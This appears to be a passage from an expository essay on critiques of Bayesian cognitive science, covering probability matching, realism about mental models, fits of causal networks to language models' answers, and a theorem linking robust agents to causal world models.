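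It can matter a good deal whether people store answers or a network that produces them. In the example of the colleague who missed a meeting, the credence that he was ill was 0.53 given his absence, and 0.12 given both his absence and a train failure. Suppose one woman has memorized these two answers and another works them out from a network. They would answer questions about these two cases identically. If both then learn that his trains fail half the time, not one day in ten, the credence in illness given his absence should fall to 0.20, but the credence given his absence and a train failure should still be 0.12. The woman with the network can work this out by changing one number, while the other has no way of knowing which of her answers is out of date.

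Several leading Bayesians replied that hardly anyone held the extreme view Jones and Love attacked, and that many modelers were already building rational process models. Davis and Rehder's mutation sampler, a later example, predicts both people's errors and their correct answers. The reply is less convincing for causal support and the blicket models, which don't specify any mental steps.

### Adjusting the model to the data

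Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers can make almost any behavior look optimal by adjusting a Bayesian model after seeing the data. Researchers can change the model's priors, its likelihoods and, if it predicts choices, its utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values each outcome.

One of their examples is that objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson proposed that this happens because people expect most things to move slowly. When the view is poor, this prior counts for more and pulls the estimate down. Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that their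 model could fit this result too, if the prior increased at high speeds.

Another example comes from soccer. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump before then. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that jumping is optimal because goalkeepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. That is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers care only about preventing goals.

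Networks give researchers similar freedom. Cook and Lewandowsky, for example, chose the eight conditional probabilities in their climate network to reproduce the answers they were trying to explain.

Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesians seldom compare their models with simpler ones. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to make everyday predictions, such as how long a 39-year-old man will live. The answers were close to those a Bayesian model gave using real statistics, and the researchers concluded that people weren't using heuristics that ignore priors. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then fitted the data equally well with a model in which each person remembers only two cases. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish later found that the Bayesian model did better in new experiments. Bowers and Davis suggested an even simpler strategy for life spans, in which people know that life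 expectancy is about 75 and add a few years for anyone already older.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that this criticism confuses a framework with a model. Experiments can refute a particular Bayesian model, but not the Bayesian framework. The same is true of the germ theory of disease, which scientists judge by whether it keeps producing useful theories of particular diseases. Other kinds of model involve just as many choices. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning rule and training examples, but these choices attract less attention because nobody has to declare them as priors.

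Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesians usually aim to show that people are optimal or that people calculate with Bayes' rule. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesians do seem to make such claims. Some clearly had, including Chater, Tenenbaum and Yuille, who wrote in 2006 that in core domains "human cognition approaches an optimal level of performance".

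The point about other frameworks is fair, but it doesn't help a model whose prior is supported only by the data it fits. The objection is much weaker when an experimenter controls the prior, as in the experiments that varied the share of blickets, or shows people the cases that determine the correct answers, as Rottman and Hastie did.

### Choosing the task and the rule for answering

Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that Bayesians choose tasks that people happen to do well. (This is Ernest Davis, not Bowers's co-author.) In one study, people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. Their answers matched a model in which people apply Newton's laws correctly to a slightly blurred view of the blocks. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics, and it predicted that people would always get them right. But children and many adults often count the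 weights and ignore their distance from the middle. If three weights sit one unit from the middle on the left and two weights sit two units from it on the right, these people expect the beam to tip left, but it tips right.

Research on causal reasoning has also had mixed results, for example on base rates in the blicket and mammogram experiments. A good fit on one task is therefore weak evidence that people reason the same way on another.

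Marcus and Davis also objected to how researchers choose their models. In one of the everyday prediction questions from 2006, a friend quotes her favorite line of a poem and gives its line number, and participants guess the poem's length. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a favorite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis checked an online collection and found that favorites are usually first or last lines, and that last lines are about twice as common as first lines.

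This assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a poem is equally likely to have 14 or 28 lines, and the friend quotes line 14. If every line is equally likely to be her favorite, the likelihood ratio is 1/14 to 1/28, or 2 to 1 in favor of the shorter poem. Suppose instead that half of all favorites are last lines, a quarter are first lines, and the rest are spread evenly over the other lines. The probability that she quotes line 14 is then 0.5 for the shorter poem and about 0.0096 for the longer one, so the ratio is 52 to 1. An answer that is optimal under one assumption can be far from optimal under the other, and the researchers hadn't measured which assumption their participants made.

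The rule that turns credences into answers matters too. In a 2012 study by Frank and Goodman, a listener hears a speaker say "blue" and divides $100 in bets on which of three objects she means: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Frank and Goodman assumed that listeners expect speakers to choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle would say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally specific, so she would say "blue" half the time. If the listener thought the objects equally likely beforehand, he should bet $60 on the blue square and $40 on the blue circle.

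But under standard decision theory, a speaker always chooses the best word. A speaker who meant the blue circle would always say "circle", so a listener who heard "blue" should put all $100 on the blue square. Marcus and Davis calculated that a model with this rule fits people's bets far worse. They concluded that the good fit depended on Frank and Goodman's choice of rule.

*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) defended the models. In their reply, *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis agreed with its point that research on communication has used the same kind of choice rule throughout. But they objected that Bayesians working on other subjects use different rules, such as taking the most probable answer or the median, without a general principle for choosing between them. They also examined a model of how infants reason about squeaky toys, which allows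 the infants four hypotheses. They counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible, from which a theorist could have built more than 7,500 Bayesian models.

Goodman and colleagues also wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that a model can be optimal given its assumptions without being the only optimal one. Marcus and Davis thought this avoided the problem. The distinction is a good answer to the charge that the models are inconsistent with one another, but it also means that a fit is evidence that people's answers are optimal only if there is separate evidence that people make the model's assumptions.

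### When only the group looks rational

The choice rule also affects what a fit shows about individuals. Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, discuss experiments in which each person picks one hypothesis. Suppose the evidence should leave each of 100 participants with credences of 0.3 in H1, 0.3 in H2 and 0.4 in H3. If they all want to be right, all 100 should pick H3. But in typical experiments, about 30 pick H1, 30 pick H2 and 40 pick H3, and the researchers count this as a success for the model.

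Eberhardt and Danks point out that four claims are then inconsistent:

- People learn and draw conclusions as Bayesians.
- They choose the option with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs.
- The experiment gives everyone nearly the same priors and utilities.
- The share of people who choose each answer matches the model's credence in it.

One of their examples is a 2007 study by Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths. Some children heard a story in which an animal had the same symptom every day for a week. Each day there were two possible causes: the animal felt scared, or it was affected by something physical, which changed from day to day. Children who hadn't heard this evidence strongly preferred physical causes, while those who had were more willing to choose fear. The researchers compared the proportion of children who chose each answer with the credences of a single ideal learner,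 and found a correlation of 0.85. But this doesn't show that any individual child had those credences. Some of the blicket results have the same weakness. If 31% of children call a block a blicket, it doesn't follow that any child had a credence of 0.31 that it was one.

Probability matching means choosing each answer with a frequency equal to its probability. It makes people less accurate than always choosing the most probable answer. In the example with three hypotheses, someone who always picks H3 is right 40% of the time, while someone who matches is right 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 34% of the time. With a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, always betting on heads wins 70% of bets and matching wins 58%.

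Matching can make sense when people compete. Suppose there is food at X with probability 0.75 and at Y with probability 0.25, and two foragers get nothing if they go to the same place. If one goes to X three quarters of the time, the other expects the same payoff from going to X (0.75 × 0.25) as from going to Y (0.25 × 0.75), so when both match, neither can do better by changing strategy. But Eberhardt and Danks see no such competition in these experiments, since one child's knowing the cause of an animal's symptoms doesn't stop another from knowing it.

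The match also wouldn't usually arise if people started with different priors and each picked the hypothesis she thought most probable. Suppose 20 of 100 people favor H1 and 80 favor H2, and the evidence supports H1 by 3 to 1. Applying Bayes' rule to the shares, as if they were credences, gives 43% for H1. But if each of the 80 started with a credence of 0.2 in H1, it would rise only to 0.43, so none of them would change her answer and the share would stay at 20%. If each of them started at 0.3, it would rise to 0.56, and everyone would pick H1. To get close to 43%, the priors would have to be spread out in just the right way.

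Eberhardt and Danks are more hopeful about a result by the economist Daniel McFadden. People who share the same values, but each deviate from them slightly at random, can make different choices even though each person picks what seems best to her. The option with the highest credence would be the most popular, but the share of people choosing each option generally wouldn't equal its credence. The two would be equal if the deviations multiplied each credence by a random factor of a particular kind, but that factor would typically have to be as large as three or four, which is hardly a small deviation.

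In their reply to Bowers and Davis, Griffiths and colleagues give an explanation of probability matching that could also answer Eberhardt and Danks. The explanation comes from Vul and colleagues, who proposed in 2009 that a person often answers with a single mental sample from her credences. If everyone does this, the group's answers will match the credences. The table shows how many bets on the biased coin someone would win if she imagined some tosses before each bet and chose the side that came up more often.

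| Tosses imagined before each bet | Bets won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 11 | 67% |
| Always bet on heads | 70% |

Someone who imagines ten more tosses wins only nine more bets in a hundred, so a single sample may be sensible when little is at stake. On this account, people don't always choose the option with the highest expected utility, unless utility includes the effort of thinking. Researchers can test whether people match less when a correct answer is worth more, as they should on this account. A child who answers the same question twice should also often change her answer, whereas she should give the same answer both times if the differences came from stable priors.

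### Tools, problems or states of mind

Even if a model fits each individual's answers, it may not describe anything in her mind. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that we should treat successful Bayesian models as useful tools and stay agnostic about whether they are true, a view philosophers call anti-realist or instrumentalist. Bayesians often start from the fact that people have to act on uncertain information. Colombo and colleagues accept this but deny that it favors Bayesian models, because there are other ways to represent uncertainty.

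One alternative represents beliefs as ranges of probabilities. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and nobody has tossed another. A person may have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. With ranges, she could give 0.48 to 0.52 for the tested coin and 0.2 to 0.8 for the other. A Bayesian model can also represent the difference, by spreading her credences about the second coin's bias more widely, so the example doesn't show which system people use. Colombo and colleagues find no clear winner on simplicity, rationality or the range of phenomena explained, and suggest that Bayesian models are popular partly because statistics and machine learning supply convenient tools. Their case would be stronger if someone showed that one of the alternatives fits judgments about causes as well as a network does.

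*Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) reports a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to keep Bayesian models but drop the idea that people are optimal. Dropping that idea removes the conflict with evidence that people reason badly. But Eberhardt and Danks warn that a Bayesian model that only summarizes behavior loses much of its appeal, since simpler models often summarize the same behavior equally well.

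Griffiths and colleagues take a position between instrumentalism and the claim that people's minds contain Bayesian machinery. They think a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about the problem people are solving. They compare it to aerodynamics, which explains why a bird's wing needs certain properties without describing muscle or bone. Aerodynamics and a biologist's account of the muscles can both be right. In the same way, a Bayesian model could explain why people's judgments rise and fall as they do, while a process model explains how people reach them.

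This kind of explanation has two parts: the behavior is a good solution to a problem, and something such as evolution or learning has led people to good solutions. Eberhardt and Danks argue that it fails if the behavior isn't rational. Applied to networks, it can explain why news of a train failure lowers people's credence that a colleague is ill, because the problem requires it, but not why they lower it too little.

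In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla defends realism, the view that when a Bayesian model explains something successfully, we have good reason to believe that it at least approximately describes real mental states and processes. On this view, a person's prior is a mental state that helps cause her judgments. Realism has an advantage when researchers change one part of a model and people's judgments about something new change to match. In *Bayes and blickets*, for example, people who had seen an unreliable machine judged new objects differently from people who had seen a reliable one. They had presumably learned and stored something about the machine, but this doesn't show that they stored a probability, and the children's judgments didn't match the model closely. Rescorla relies mainly on research into perception, movement and navigation, so the case for realism may be weaker for judgments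 about interest rates or burglar alarms.

In *Unifying the Mind*, Danks (2014) proposes that people use one store of knowledge to learn about causes, sort things into categories and make decisions. They hold this knowledge roughly in the form of diagrams that record which things are relevant to one another and how strongly. Danks is a realist about these diagrams but not necessarily about Bayesian updating, since a person could keep a diagram of what affects what and change it by some rule other than Bayes'. This view is compatible with the criticism he and Eberhardt made of the evidence for Bayesian models.

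Danks gives the example of someone trying to turn on the lights in an unfamiliar room. She tries a switch, learns that it controls the lights, works out what will happen if she flips it again and decides what to do. Psychologists usually study learning, reasoning and deciding separately, but she moves between them without effort. Danks thinks this is because all three use the same diagram, switch→lights. The arrows would also help explain how people ignore most of what they know, since someone thinking about the lights can start with the variables that point to them. That bears on Pearl and Russell's question about how people choose the few variables that matter, although it doesn't explain how people come to have the right arrows.

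Danks supports the proposal partly by showing that many existing theories can be rewritten as operations on diagrams, including some that make conflicting predictions. This shows that the framework is broad, but it also means that the success of one of those theories is only weak evidence that people have diagrams in their heads, because Danks could have rewritten its rival in the same way. A more demanding test would be to teach people about a causal link in one task and see whether they use it in another without further training. If they could answer questions about the link but ignored it when making decisions, that would count against the idea that people use a shared store for both.

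Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) trace much of the dispute to rational analysis, the method of predicting what people will do by working out the best solution to the problem they face. They tentatively conclude that a modified form of Bayesian cognitive science can survive the objections.

### Fitting networks to language models

Language models are a useful comparison because they are neural networks that learn by predicting text, and nobody builds them as causal networks. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) gave more than 20 of them the same causal questions that people had answered in earlier research, and fitted noisy-OR networks to both sets of answers.

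All eleven questions were about two causes with a common effect. Some asked how likely the effect was, and others asked how likely one cause was given information about the effect, the other cause or both. The language models answered with a number from 0 to 100, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought). The fitted network has four adjustable numbers: a strength for each cause, a prior that both causes share, and a leak, which is the strength of the unmentioned background causes. A simpler version has three because it makes the two strengths equal, and Dettki used AIC to choose between the versions.

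To measure the fit, Dettki left out each question in turn, fitted the network to the others and predicted the missing answer. A score (R²) of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average.

| Answers | R² |
|---|---|
| People | 0.937 |
| Typical language model, answering immediately | 0.933 |
| Typical language model, with chain of thought | 0.941 |
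| Best fit (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | up to 0.99 |
| Worst fit, answering immediately (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 0.277 |
| Worst fit, with chain of thought (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.692 |

Writing out its reasoning helped a model most where it had been inconsistent. It also raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and people's from about 0.34 to 0.85, about the level Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without writing out its reasoning.

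Of the 30 language models and settings Dettki compared, 27 explained away to some extent, and 24 did so more than people. (Dettki gives people's average as 0.09 in one place and zero in another, but both are small.) Eight committed Markov violations when they answered immediately. Their credence in one cause depended on the other even without information about the effect, as people's did. OpenAI's o3 committed no such violations and explained away strongly. Chain of thought reduced most violations but made some worse. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the latest ones.

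The amount of explaining away may have varied because the fitted leaks and strengths differed. Models with strong explaining away and no Markov violations had leaks of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. The others had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82. The table gives the credences for one network of each kind, with a prior of 0.5 for each cause.

| | Leak 0.05, strengths 0.9 | Leak 0.5, strengths 0.5 |
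|---|---|---|
| Cause, given the effect and no other cause | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Cause, given the effect and the other cause | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Amount of explaining away | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Weak explaining away is not always a mistake. If the effect often has some unmentioned cause, its occurrence is poor evidence for either of the two causes in the question, so there is little to explain away. Dettki's instructions didn't tell the language models whether to consider other causes, so a high leak may reflect a reasonable reading of the question.

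Markov violations can't be explained in this way, because no choice of leak and strengths can produce them. Despite these violations, the network fitted people's answers with an R² of 0.937. A high R² can hide such errors because most of the variation comes from easy comparisons, such as whether the effect is more likely with both causes than with neither.

Suppose someone answers eleven questions of this kind exactly as the network with a leak of 0.05 would, except that she gives one cause a credence of 0.6 when the other is present and 0.4 when it is absent, while the network gives 0.5 both times. The network's R² would still be about 0.98. If she instead made no Markov violations but didn't explain away at all, giving one cause 0.67 whenever the effect was present, R² would still be about 0.92. The errors that distinguish a network from its rivals may thus hardly affect R², so researchers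 need to test for them separately.

Even a perfect score would only show that a language model's answers match a network's. The language model could have learned the pattern from texts about causes, or it could apply Bayes' rule step by step in its written reasoning. Researchers can investigate further by changing the numbers inside the language model that seem to represent one cause, then checking whether its other answers change as the network predicts, which they can't do with people.

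### When good choices require a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem in 2024 that connects behavior to causal knowledge more tightly. It concerns an agent that makes decisions in an environment where someone may intervene on any of the variables, and the agent knows about each intervention before it chooses. If the agent always chooses as well as possible, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for the variables that affect its success. If it falls slightly short of the best choice, its choices still determine an approximate causal model. The theorem requires a few conditions, including that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that its success depends on.

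Choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for betting correctly on whether the grass will be wet, and knows that turning the sprinkler on makes it wet with probability 0.8. A researcher turns the sprinkler on and announces that, with probability q, she will dry the grass before checking it. The probability of wet grass is now 0.8 × (1 − q). The agent should bet on wet grass as long as this is above 0.5, and switch when q passes 0.375. A researcher who doesn't know the 0.8 can calculate it from the switch, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. By repeating this with other interventions, she can work out the rest of the causal network.

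This is much stronger than a good fit to eleven answers. Dettki's questions involved observations rather than interventions, and the instructions supplied the causal structure. The theorem applies only to agents that choose well after a very wide range of interventions, and neither people nor language models have shown this ability. People's neglect of screening off and their weak explaining away suggest that people would often fail to choose well.

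The theorem also leaves open how the agent stores its knowledge. An agent could in principle store a list of the best choice after every intervention, and a researcher could reconstruct the network from that list even though the agent never used one. But the list soon becomes too long as variables are added. If an intervention can switch each variable on, switch it off or leave it alone, thirty variables have 3^30 combinations, or about 206 trillion, while a network with few arrows may need only a couple of hundred probabilities. An agent with limited memory that chose well after all those interventions would need a compact way to store what it knew, and a causal network is an obvious candidate. Three variables have only 27 combinations, few enough to memorize, so experiments with larger systems would better test whether people store anything like a network.
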